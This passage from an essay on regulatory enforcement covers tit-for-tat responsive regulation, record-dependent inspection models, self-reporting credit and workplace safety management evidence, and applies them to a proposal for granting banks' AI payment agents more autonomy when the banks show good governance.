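The weight *w* depends on the firm's cost of capital and on how likely it thinks another round is. Scholz assumes a cost of capital of about 20%, which makes *w* roughly 0.8 for a firm certain to meet the regulator again. But if the firm thinks the chance of another round is below about 62%, *w* falls under 0.5 and the firm does better by evading. A start-up running out of money could easily be in this position.

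Scholz also assumes that the regulator knows by the end of each round what the firm did. Suppose instead that the regulator takes two rounds to notice cheating and is then strict for a single round, in which the firm complies. The firm has saved $1 million twice and pays an extra $2 million once. Because later costs count for less, the firm gains by cheating however patient it is. To deter it, the regulator would have to punish for longer or more severely, which requires the upper part of the pyramid.

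### Rewards for good conduct

Under responsive regulation, regulators trust a firm by default and treat it gently until it misbehaves. The proposal instead requires a firm to demonstrate its governance before it gets any latitude.

The part of the theory closest to the proposal is a later addition, a "pyramid of supports" alongside the pyramid of sanctions. Braithwaite describes it in *Responsive regulation*, an online guide to the theory. The regulator looks for what a firm does well and encourages it, first with praise and then with rewards such as prizes or grants. The hope is that leading firms will set a higher standard, which the rest of the industry will have to follow. But a prize leaves the safeguards in place, unlike permission to run an agent without approval.

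Braithwaite (2002) argues in *Rewards and Regulation* that rewards work better in markets than in regulation, because a firm in a market usually has competitors and no easy way to fix the outcome. A regulator's power mostly faces no such competition, so a firm is more likely to try to game the system. Braithwaite concludes that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation. If he is right, a bank that wants permission to drop human approval may put its effort into impressing the regulator instead of improving its controls. Kolieb is less wary of rewards and redraws the pyramid as a "regulatory diamond" to make room for them in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*.

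### Tests on Australian firms

The most direct test of the theory used a survey of large Australian businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, 999 firms returned the questionnaire. Most large firms probably had an opinion of the ACCC, because its previous chair, Allan Fels, who had recently retired, had spent years aggressively publicising its cases.

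*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) measured how firms thought the ACCC had reacted to them during investigation and enforcement, and how the firms had reacted in turn. It tested a tit-for-tat version of responsive regulation and a version based on restorative justice, in which the regulator treats the firm with respect and tries to get it to accept responsibility and repair the harm.

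"Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement" found little sign that regulators were using tit-for-tat. Where they did, there was a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes to compliance. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version improved attitudes, but it had no effect on behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that one strategy would improve both.

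The more important finding for the proposal may be that firms rarely experienced tit-for-tat. The ACCC had strong powers and a reputation for using them, yet few firms felt that it adjusted its treatment of them to their conduct. A bank will not invest in better controls to earn latitude if it sees no connection between its conduct and how the regulator treats it.

In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used the same survey to test whether a firm's view of the ACCC affected its compliance management and attitudes. They grouped firms by whether they saw the regulator as threatening, unthreatening, or both strong and fair. Firms that saw it as threatening did somewhat more to manage compliance, though the questionnaire is the only evidence of this. Firms that saw it as strong and fair did better on both compliance management and attitudes, as the theory predicts, but they were a minority.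 A firm's resources and management style, they add, probably mattered more than its view of the regulator.

A survey taken at one time can't establish what caused what. A well-run firm may both comply more and get along better with the regulator, which would produce the same pattern even if the regulator's style had no effect. Braithwaite cites later statistical work, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, as evidence that the approach works.

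### Objections and replies

Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) accepts that the pyramid was an advance on pure punishment or pure persuasion, but doubts that many regulators can use it as described. Part of the evidence comes from fifty interviews at the UK's environment and food department in 2005. In fishing, for example, crews reported their own catches, inspectors could check only a small proportion of landings, and no one could determine how many offences went undetected. Without that information, an inspector does not know which crews to punish or forgive.

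Firms' motives are another difficulty. If inspectors already know that a problem comes mostly from firms that ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated some of this. They thought that most managers have both a profit-seeking and a law-abiding side, and that regulators should give the law-abiding side a chance because it is hard to tell in advance which will prevail. Baldwin and Black report that Braithwaite later moved towards the critics. He still starts with negotiation, but the next step depends on the firm: more dialogue if it is virtuous, deterrence if it is calculating, and removal of its licence if it is incompetent or irrational.

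Simple tit-for-tat requires a regulator to know only what a firm did, but Braithwaite's revision also requires it to judge what kind of firm it is dealing with. This is hard because a calculating firm has good reason to look virtuous. The theory therefore depends on something like the third premise, that a regulator can tell good governance from the appearance of it.

A threat is also useless against a firm that is willing to comply but unable to. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest getting such a firm to accept expert advice, with loss of its licence as the last resort. With AI agents, though, the weakness may lie outside the firm. A bank that buys its agent from a developer may have no way to correct the underlying model, however hard the regulator presses. But pressure can still lead the bank to narrow what the agent is allowed to do.

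Baldwin and Black also note that a firm often answers to several regulators. Three kinds of public body helped enforce the rules on identifying cattle, for instance, and a farmer who hears different things from each may not notice that one of them is getting tougher. A bank's payment agent could raise the same problem if the financial regulator relaxed its supervision just as the data protection regulator opened an investigation. One reply is that one regulator can step in when another lacks the power to escalate. This requires them to share information and agree on priorities, which Baldwin and Black think is difficult. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public-interest groups a formal role, which adds another party to coordinate.

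Finally, Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who objects that the pyramid is unfair because it ties punishment to cooperation instead of harm. A firm that injures many people but apologises could be punished less than one that disputes a trivial breach. Published guidelines can limit this, but they remove some of the flexibility that made the pyramid attractive.

### The Hampton Report and UK law

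The idea entered UK law indirectly. The Hampton Report, which the businessman Philip Hampton wrote for the Treasury in 2005, recommended that all regulators direct inspections and enforcement to where the risks are greatest. This differs from starting gently with everyone and escalating. But Hampton also wanted quick and meaningful penalties for persistent offenders, and a follow-up review by the lawyer Richard Macrory in 2006 found that many regulators lacked them. They could only advise or prosecute, and the courts often imposed fines too low to deter a calculating offender.

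Parliament responded with the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, which allows ministers to give regulators the intermediate sanctions they lacked. These include civil fines, orders to stop a harmful activity, and enforcement undertakings, in which a firm offers to put things right and the regulator accepts this instead of prosecuting. The FCA has separate powers under financial services law, ranging from private warnings and fines to restricting or cancelling a firm's permission to operate.

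### Two failures of an AI agent

Tit-for-tat can work on a bank that deploys an AI agent only if there is time for several rounds, the regulator can see what the bank did in each, and everyone can survive the first mistakes. The pressure falls on the people who run the bank, because the agent holds no licence that the regulator could revoke.

Suppose a bank's agent may pay invoices of up to £5,000 without approval. Some suppliers send the same invoice twice under different numbers, and the agent pays both. The bank reports such errors to the regulator every month, and the regulator checks the reports against the agent's logs. In the first month the agent makes forty double payments, and the suppliers return the money. The regulator asks the bank to fix the problem, then judges whether the bank is cooperating by what it does next.

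If the bank adds a check and the number falls to two, the regulator does nothing more. If the bank promises a check but never builds it, the regulator will see that in next month's figures. It can then send a warning, require an employee to approve payments for three months, impose a fine, and eventually withdraw permission to run the agent. Each step is worse for the bank than adding the check would have been, and the worst harm in the meantime is some temporary overpayment.

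Now suppose agents at a dozen firms manage spare cash for business customers. One morning a false report spreads that a medium-sized bank is insolvent. The agents read it and move their customers' deposits elsewhere within minutes, before any employee has looked at the report. By lunchtime the bank has run out of cash. The regulator has had no time to send a warning, and would have seen little reason to send one in the earlier logs, because withdrawing money from a troubled bank is sensible when only one customer does it. It is also unclear which firm the regulator should punish. In Scholz's terms, a player who expects no further round has a *w* of zero, so threats about future treatment don't deter it.

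Under the theory, a regulator can skip persuasion when the potential harm is this large. Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption, and Baldwin and Black say that a regulator may be right to go straight to the upper levels where a risk is potentially catastrophic. For firms that deterrence cannot reach, Ayres and Braithwaite turn to incapacitation, which means taking away their ability to do the harm. In the case of the deposits, the regulator would have to do this before the first failure. It could limit how much money any agent may move in an hour without human approval, and apply the limit to every firm however good its governance, much like the hard ceiling that Boddy and Joseph propose.

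Persuasion would still be useful below that limit. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who arrived as friendly advisers learned far more than those who arrived as enforcers, because staff would take them aside and point out problems. A regulator may depend on such conversations to learn about near misses, such as agents almost emptying a bank.

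## Scrutiny that depends on a firm's record

Tit-for-tat works only if the regulator finds out what a firm did in each round, but most regulators can inspect only a small share of firms in any year. Economists have studied what such a regulator can achieve by inspecting firms with bad records more often than others. The proposal's first premise is that firms respond to conditional treatment, and this research gives the most precise account of why they might, along with some of the best evidence that they do.

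### Harrington's model

Research on scrutiny that depends on a firm's record began with a puzzle about American pollution control. Most firms seemed to comply most of the time, even though the expected fine was less than the cost of obeying the rules. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that in an average year Connecticut knew of about 800 violations but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and that the average penalty was $221.

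Overstated compliance figures may explain part of the puzzle. Regulators usually list a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the US government's auditor, which estimated that only 3% of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the lenient group and fines violators there little or nothing. It inspects the strict group more often and fines violators more. Firms move between groups only after an inspection. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group has a chance of moving back.

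The regulator needs this arrangement because it can't simply threaten an enormous fine. The law may cap fines, politicians may object to large ones, and a firm can't pay more than it has.

A firm in this position has three sensible policies. It complies in both groups if complying is very cheap, and in neither if complying is very expensive. At costs in between, it violates the rules in the lenient group, then complies in the strict group until the regulator moves it back.

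### A worked example

Suppose every bank with a payment agent must have staff review a sample of the agent's decisions each quarter. The sums below are invented and in thousands of pounds.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of inspection each quarter | 10% | 40% |
| Fine for a violation | 0 | 200 |
| Inspector finds a violation | Bank moves to the strict group | Bank stays |
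| Inspector finds compliance | Bank stays | Bank moves to the lenient group |

The bank weights costs in the next quarter 0.9 times as heavily as costs in this one. This discount factor plays the same role as *w* in Scholz's game.

Take a bank that reviews its agent only when it is in the strict group. Let *L* be its expected costs from now on, with later costs discounted, if it starts in the lenient group, and *S* the same if it starts in the strict group. Then:

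*L* = 0.9 × (0.9*L* + 0.1*S*)

*S* = 100 + 0.9 × (0.6*S* + 0.4*L*)

In each line, the 0.9 before the brackets is the discount factor, and the numbers inside are the chances of staying or moving. The solution is *L* ≈ 164 and *S* ≈ 345, so being in the strict group costs the bank about 182 more.

This policy is the cheapest one for the bank. In the strict group, skipping the review would save 100. The expected fine is 40% of 200, or 80, which would not deter the bank by itself. But the bank would also give up a 40% chance of release, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 182, or about 65. The total expected loss is about 145, so the bank does the review. In the lenient group, the bank skips the review because doing so still saves 100 and carries only a 10% risk of a move to the strict group, an expected cost of about 16.

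The bank spends an average of ten quarters violating in the lenient group before an inspector catches it, then two and a half complying in the strict group before an inspector clears it. It therefore complies a fifth of the time. Across all banks, the regulator inspects 16% each quarter. If it spread those inspections evenly and fined every violator it caught 200, the expected fine would be 32, too low to make any bank comply.

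This is what Harrington meant by leverage. The bank complies even though complying costs more than the expected fine, because it also wants to get out of the strict group. With the same odds and fines, it would still comply if the review cost as much as 231, nearly three times the expected fine.

The example is also awkward for anyone who wants to reward good records. At any time, four in five banks are in the lenient group, and none of them is reviewing its agent. Only the banks under strict scrutiny obey the rule. A place in the lenient group shows that an inspector once found the bank following the rule and that none has caught it breaking it since.

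The result is this extreme partly because all the banks are alike. If some would review their agents anyway, perhaps because their customers insist on it, they would end up in the lenient group and stay there. The group would include both careful and lucky banks, and the regulator could not tell them apart without inspecting them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs, and may not hold otherwise.

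### A test on students

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006), Cason and Gangadharan paid 114 American undergraduates small sums of real money to play firms that repeatedly chose whether to comply. Students in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The experimenters varied the cost of complying and the chance of leaving the strict group after a clean inspection.

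In the lenient group, the students behaved much as Harrington's model predicts. It predicts that they always violate when complying costs 100 or more, and they did so between 73% and 93% of the time. In the strict group, where the expected fine was 150, their behaviour was less clear-cut. The table shows how often students in the strict group violated, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of release | 90% chance of release |
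|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The middle row is the test of leverage, because complying cost more than the expected fine. A better chance of release should have made every violator comply, but violations fell only from 49% to 37%. It also reduced violations in the bottom row, where the model predicts no effect. The students responded to the prospect of release, but more weakly and more evenly across the rows than they would have if they had calculated perfectly.

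Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes are expensive. The cheapest version of Harrington's scheme gives firms only a slight reason to comply. People that close to indifferent would comply only about half the time, so a regulator has to make release worth clearly more than it costs to earn. A bank with a compliance department may calculate better than a student playing for about $13, but its managers will not have a table of the inspection odds.

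Mistakes by inspectors can also undermine a scheme. A tougher design by the economist Joseph Greenberg adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. In theory this cuts violations sharply. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes fail compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period.

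### Evidence from polluting factories

American regulators treat air polluters roughly as Harrington described. In 2011, workers at a large oil refinery in Texas closed a valve they should have left open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. Regulators classed the refinery as a "high priority violator". When it had a minor release the next year, they fined it twice as much as they had for similar releases before the leak. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control, including better monitoring of its emissions.

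*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this escalation using records for more than 100,000 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. In a given quarter, regulators inspected 8.5% of plants in good standing, 23.4% of ordinary violators and 39.6% of high priority violators. Average fines ranged from about $40 a quarter for a plant in good standing to about $8,000 for a high priority violator.

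Blundell and colleagues used the timing of plants' investments to work out how much plants disliked fines, inspections and the high priority violator label. They estimated that the average plant disliked the label alone as much as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, perhaps because it hurt the plant's reputation. They then simulated a system in which ordinary and high priority violators face the same fines. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant, the regulator would have to raise total fines by 519%.

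These effects are large, though they come from a simulation and not from a regulator that actually abolished escalation. They support the first premise more strongly than anything in the Australian surveys. But the simulation removes the harsher treatment of bad performers and does not test giving good performers more freedom, which is the other half of the proposal. Making the fines for high priority violators even steeper would have had little further effect.

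In the American system, a plant has to resolve all its outstanding violations to escape closer scrutiny, which takes investment, whereas a firm in Harrington's model can escape after one clean inspection. Equipment that the plant buys for this purpose keeps working afterwards, but a bank that assigns staff to review its agent can move them to other work the week after the scrutiny eases. Conditional treatment may therefore produce more lasting results for controls that a bank builds once, such as a payment cap in the agent's software, than for those that need continuing effort.

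### How lightly to treat a good record

Even if regulators should be harder on firms with bad records, they still have to decide how lenient to be with the others. Shimshack and Ward (2022), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that an additional sanction under the US Clean Water Act deters ten times as many violations when the regulator aims it at infrequent violators instead of frequent ones.

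A threat takes few of a regulator's resources if the regulator rarely has to carry it out. Fining a firm takes staff time and legal work, and may bring complaints from politicians. Shimshack and Ward followed 1,001 large industrial facilities between 2000 and 2006. The frequent violators, about a fifth of them, committed a serious violation in 13% of months, compared with 0.4% for the rest. They also paid about six times as much per violation.

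If the regulator raises fines by 1% for both kinds of facility, it prevents about twenty times as many violations at a frequent violator as at an infrequent one, because there are more to prevent. But it has to fine the frequent violator about 32 times as often, and each fine is already six times as large. Assuming that the effort of imposing a fine grows in proportion to its size, the increase takes nearly 200 times as much effort at the frequent violator. The regulator therefore gets roughly ten times as much deterrence per unit of effort from infrequent violators.

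The two pollution studies are compatible because they address different questions. Blundell and colleagues ask what would happen if regulators stopped escalating altogether, while Shimshack and Ward ask where to direct a little more effort in a system that already escalates steeply. A regulator could accept both by keeping heavier penalties for repeat offenders and fining first offenders more often than it does now. Shimshack and Ward do not propose equal or higher penalties for infrequent violators, and they note that fairness may matter as well as efficiency.

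The finding does count against excusing firms from fines because of their good records. A regulator that promised its best banks immunity would give up the threat that is easiest for it to maintain. It should be more willing to offer them other kinds of latitude, such as permission for more autonomy, while still fining them for violations.

### Choosing firms at random

In the worked example, half of all inspections take place in the lenient group, where they serve only to find banks to move to the strict group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that the regulator can do without these inspections by moving firms into the strict group by lottery and letting them out only when an inspector finds them complying. A firm in the strict group has the same reason to comply as before, because it cares about how long it can expect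 to stay out once released, and the lottery can set that time as well as inspections can.

The saving is considerable. These are the shares of banks that a regulator would have to inspect each quarter to get the same result as in the example, with banks complying one quarter in five:

| Scheme | Share inspected |
|---|---|
| Harrington's scheme with the odds in the example | 16% |
| A fixed fifth of banks, each facing a 50% chance of inspection | 10% |
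| Harrington's scheme with the most economical odds | 8% |
| Friesen's lottery | 4% |

In the second row, the regulator concentrates on some banks and ignores the others, regardless of their records. This is a fairer comparison than spreading inspections evenly, and it makes the leverage look more modest. Harrington's scheme beats it only if the regulator chooses the odds well, which requires knowing what compliance costs the banks.

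The lottery also weakens the link between a good record and lenient treatment. A clean inspection gets a bank out of the strict group, but the bank can be drawn again the next quarter, however well it has behaved. This prevents any bank from staying in the lenient group for years by avoiding detection, though it may seem unfair to careful banks.

Neither scheme helps a regulator that needs every firm to comply all the time. Friesen shows that targeting then saves nothing, because a firm that always complies has no reason to fear the strict group. Only the penalty in the lenient group can keep such a firm compliant, and it has to be as strong as it would be without any groups. The lottery's limit is even lower, since with the costs and fines in the example it cannot make banks comply more than about 73% of the time. Partial compliance may be acceptable when the errors are duplicate invoices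 that suppliers refund, but not when agents could empty a bank in a morning.

### Credit for reporting mistakes

Many regulators also give firms credit for reporting their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a firm meets nine conditions. These include finding the violation through an audit or similar programme, disclosing it within 21 days, normally correcting it within 60 days, and having no recent similar violation. The firm must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule.

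Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, added this kind of credit to Harrington's model. In her version, firms can commit deliberate violations, such as not paying for pollution control, and accidental ones, such as a leaking tank that the firm will not discover unless it audits itself. A firm in the strict group can earn its release by passing an inspection or by reporting and fixing an accidental violation.

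Rewarding reports leads firms to look for more accidents and fix what they find. It can either reduce or increase deliberate violations. Some firms start to control their pollution, because a report does not help them if an inspector catches them in a deliberate violation. Others stop controlling it, because reporting an accident is a cheaper way to leave the strict group. Firms in the lenient group may also relax their controls, because the strict group is now easier to leave.

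Stafford finds that these switches happen only within fairly narrow cost ranges, but no one knows how many firms fall within them. How firms have used the policy also gives some reason for concern. She cites an analysis of early disclosures that found most were about reporting and record-keeping, and suggested that firms might use small confessions to distract regulators from larger problems.

A bank could do the same with its payment agent. It might report every misspelt supplier name it finds in the logs and earn a reputation for openness, while saving money by not testing the agent against forged invoices. The regulator can reduce this risk by giving credit only for reports of errors that matter and by continuing to test the controls the bank doesn't mention.

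### A record and a governance assessment

All these schemes reward observed compliance, whereas the proposal would reward demonstrated governance. A record is what the regulator has seen of a firm's past compliance with particular rules, while a governance assessment is a judgement about how well the firm's staff, tests and controls will manage its risks. The condition that a firm find its violation through an audit programme is the closest these studies come to rewarding governance, but the firm still has to report and correct an actual violation to get any credit.

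A bank's record and an assessment of its controls can easily differ. A bank that is about to launch its first agent has no record, but it may have excellent controls. Another may have run an agent for two years without an incident because no one tried to defraud it. A record can also go out of date as soon as the bank replaces the underlying model, while an assessment could take account of the change. So a regulator has good reasons to want an assessment as well as a record.

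But an assessment is easier to get wrong than a check of a pipe's discharge against a limit, and Harrington assumed that inspections are always correct. Suppose instead that inspectors in the worked example sometimes pass a bank that isn't really reviewing its agent. The bank pays no fine, and if it was in the strict group, it leaves that group. Once inspectors make this mistake in about a third of inspections, a bank does better to skip the review even in the strict group, and compliance falls from one quarter in five to zero. The behavior of Cason and Gangadharan's students suggests that the decline would be more gradual in practice, but the first premise still depends on the third, that a regulator can tell good governance from its appearance.

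The proposal has an advantage over Harrington's scheme, however, because it lets the regulator reward firms without inspecting them less. Harrington rewards firms with lighter inspection, so the regulator has the least information about the firms it trusts most. The proposal instead rewards them with permission to run an agent without human approval, which is valuable even if inspections continue. Suppose banks in the lenient group get this permission and lose it if an inspector catches them skipping the review. If the regulator inspects them 10% of the time, a bank will keep reviewing its agent only if the permission saves it about 511 a quarter, five times the cost of the review. If the regulator inspects them 40% of the time, as often as the strict group, a saving of about 128 is enough.

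Rewarding firms for compliance can raise the compliance rate and still leave society worse off. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* shows this in a model where firms are free to avoid the regulated activity, and the regulator punishes violators and rewards firms with a strong record of compliance. Running an AI agent is such an activity, since a bank can always keep its payment staff. A generous reward may persuade the bank to deploy an agent it would otherwise not have used.

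## Regulating management systems: the evidence from workplace safety

The second premise is that better governance means less harm. Unless that is true, rewarding firms for good governance doesn't help the public. Workplace safety is a good place to test the premise because regulators have asked employers for safety management systems for decades, and employers and insurers count injuries.

A safety management system is a firm's routine for finding hazards, controlling them, training staff and learning from accidents. It covers much the same tasks as AI governance.

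### Rules about planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans its work, carries it out, or produces results. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan, a technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps, and a performance-based rule sets a result. For a bank's payment agent, a technology-based rule might require software that checks every supplier's account number, and a performance-based rule might allow one wrong payment in 10,000. A management-based rule would require the bank to work out how its agent could go wrong, choose its own controls and keep records of how they perform.

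American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore adopted management-based rules, which require each plant to list the hazards at every stage of its process and pick the points where it can control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitors whether batches meet it, and records what it did about any that didn't.

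Coglianese and Lazer expect the best kind of rule to depend on how alike the firms are and how easily the regulator can measure results:

| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Technology-based | Management-based |

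Payment agents seem to belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Banks set them up differently and may replace the underlying model often, and a regulator can't easily count an agent's mistakes. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that the same conditions can make it hard for the regulator to define good management.

Management-based regulation is one form of meta-regulation. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge how well they do it. The legal scholar Christine Parker, who ran the Australian surveys with Nielsen, developed a broader version in *The Open Corporation* (2002). Her version includes other legal pressure on firms to govern themselves, such as smaller fines for those with good compliance systems.

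Parker wants managers to commit to the law's aims, acquire the skills to meet them and build them into everyday work. The firm then evaluates its own system, and the regulator checks that evaluation and uses what it learns to revise its own approach. She also wants the law to keep holding firms responsible for results, because a firm can follow every procedure and still do harm.

### Firms that would rather not look

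A firm may have good reason to avoid studying its own risks. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks a planning exercise has a 10% chance of uncovering a $1 million saving and will otherwise find nothing useful. The exercise is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise uncovers a measure that would benefit only the public, and that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value of the exercise, before the cost of planning, becomes:

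0.1 × $1m − 0.1 × $2m = −$100,000

The firm now prefers not to look for improvements, so it never finds the one that would have paid for itself. If planning costs $50,000, the regulator has to make the expected penalty for not planning higher than $150,000. It also has to make the expected penalty for not adopting the expensive measure higher than $2 million, or the firm will write the plan and not act on it.

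A bank faces the same choice when deciding whether to test its payment agent with forged invoices, because the tests may show that the system needs an expensive rebuild. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators usually have to enforce both planning and follow-through, and that firms will still be tempted to hide what they find.

The exception is when the firm's interests largely coincide with the public's. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because using fewer chemicals often saves money.

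In the early years of the food rules, plants' written safety plans were poor, but results for the meat itself were better. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, nearly always including an incomplete hazard analysis. Its inspectors were in the plants continuously but lacked the expertise to judge the plans. The Food and Drug Administration, which covers fish, visited processors about once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so its inspectors could only read the paperwork.

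Yet salmonella in meat and poultry fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes. Massachusetts firms, for example, cut their toxic emissions by more than the national average in the 1990s, but so did firms in many neighbouring states without such a law.

### Whether certified firms have fewer injuries

A better test compares firms that adopt a management system with similar firms that don't. Selection can still bias this comparison, because firms that are already safe may be keener to get a certificate. That selection helps a regulator that only wants to identify safe firms. But if the regulator wants to get firms to improve, the system itself has to prevent injuries.

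Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found both effects in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, a study of OHSAS 18001, an international standard that requires certain safety procedures but no particular injury rate. They combined 1995 to 2016 certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

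One study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries and illnesses changed in each group. It estimated that certification reduced them by 20%. However, matching can account only for differences that appear in the data. If a new plant manager cares about safety, for example, the plant may get certified and have fewer accidents even if certification itself has no effect.

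Canadian programmes are closer to the proposal because they reward firms for passing an audit. An employer that earns a Certificate of Recognition (COR) usually pays lower premiums for workers' compensation insurance, and in some sectors has an advantage in bidding for contracts. An early comparison in British Columbia found that more than 5,000 certified firms had rates of serious injury 12% to 17% lower than other firms' (Institute for Work & Health, *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*, 2016). But Christopher McLeod, who led the research, told OHS Insider that its design could not show whether the programme caused the difference.

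A later Alberta study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024), matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. After certification, the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 14% relative to the uncertified firms, while the rate of disabling injuries fell by only 3%.

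The gap between those figures is a reason for caution. Alberta counts an injury as disabling if the worker either misses time or moves to modified duties. Some of the 14% may therefore reflect certified firms getting better at finding lighter work for injured people, rather than preventing injuries. Lighter work helps the worker and the insurer, but it doesn't prevent the accident. This explanation doesn't fit the American results, because Viswanathan and colleagues found that cases leading to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%.

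The Canadian research also offers some support for the third premise, that a regulator can recognise good governance. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that, among construction firms in British Columbia, those that scored between 96% and 100% on the audit had clearly lower injury rates than those that passed with the minimum of 80%. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially those on investigating accidents and on assessing and controlling hazards. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden this, and McLeod's team could tell which parts mattered only by comparing the scores with injuries.

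The researchers found no effect among Alberta employers with ten or fewer workers, who can use a simpler version of the programme. For these firms, a formal system may add little to what the owner can see by walking around.

Ontario's experience raises a different doubt, because the measured effect of its programme depended on whether COVID-19 claims were counted. In November 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the province's workers' compensation board launched a voluntary programme that gives firms a badge and a premium rebate for completing safety topics. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms and matched firms outside the programme for up to four years. They found no clear effect on the overall rate of injuries and illnesses that kept people off work. When they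 excluded COVID-19 claims, the rate fell by 9% among the first group of firms to join and 11% among the second, relative to the matched firms.

Manufacturers did best, with a 19% reduction excluding COVID-19, while healthcare and construction firms showed no clear improvement. Sivaraj and colleagues note that the programme's designers had not planned for a pandemic, though the board added new topics in 2020. A system that helps with familiar hazards may do little about a new one. This is a concern for AI agents because firms can't list in advance everything an agent might do.

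### California's written programmes

All these certificates are voluntary. A firm that adopts a system because the law requires it may do the minimum. California is a test of this because it has required every employer to have an injury and illness prevention programme since 1991. The employer must put someone in charge of the programme, look for and correct hazards, investigate injuries and train staff.

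*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, RAND, 2011) found no sign that California's rate of workplace deaths improved relative to other states after its rule requiring these programmes began. The researchers then looked at individual workplaces in manufacturing, transport, wholesale and healthcare. If the programmes prevent injuries, workplaces that inspectors cited for breaking the rule should have had worse records before the citation and improved afterwards.

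Employers cited only for lacking a written programme had, if anything, better safety records than employers with no violations. Employers cited for specific failures, such as not training workers or not investigating accidents, had worse records. Injury rates fell by more than 20% after citations for these specific failures, but citations for lacking a written programme had no such effect.

The decline appeared whether or not an accident had prompted the inspection, which makes it less likely that the workplaces were just recovering from an unusually bad year. But it appeared only in data that covered mostly larger workplaces. Injury reports to insurers showed no effect, though many employers had failed to file them.

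Inspectors cited the specific failures in only about 5% of inspections. Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often just asked whether the employer had a written document. Training and accident investigations apparently distinguished safe employers from dangerous ones, but the document didn't. This is a problem for any regulator inclined to give credit for a responsible AI policy, which nearly every UK financial firm already has.

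Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that an inspector who finds a hazard should ask the manager how the safety programme allowed it to arise. British inspectors do something similar. A bank supervisor could ask a bank a similar question after finding that its AI agent had paid a forged invoice. The bank would have to explain which control should have stopped the payment and why it didn't, and a policy document would do little to explain that.

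### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has offered latitude for good safety management since 1982. To join the top level of its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), a site must have injury rates below its industry's average and a full safety management system that its workers help to run. An OSHA team spends several days on site reading records, looking for hazards and interviewing staff. The site then evaluates itself every year, and OSHA returns every few years to check that it still qualifies.

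In return, OSHA takes the site off its list for routine inspections. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious accident or a formal complaint from a worker, and all the safety rules still apply. Because a site qualifies on both its record and an assessment of its governance, a false pass should be easier to catch than if OSHA assessed only management.

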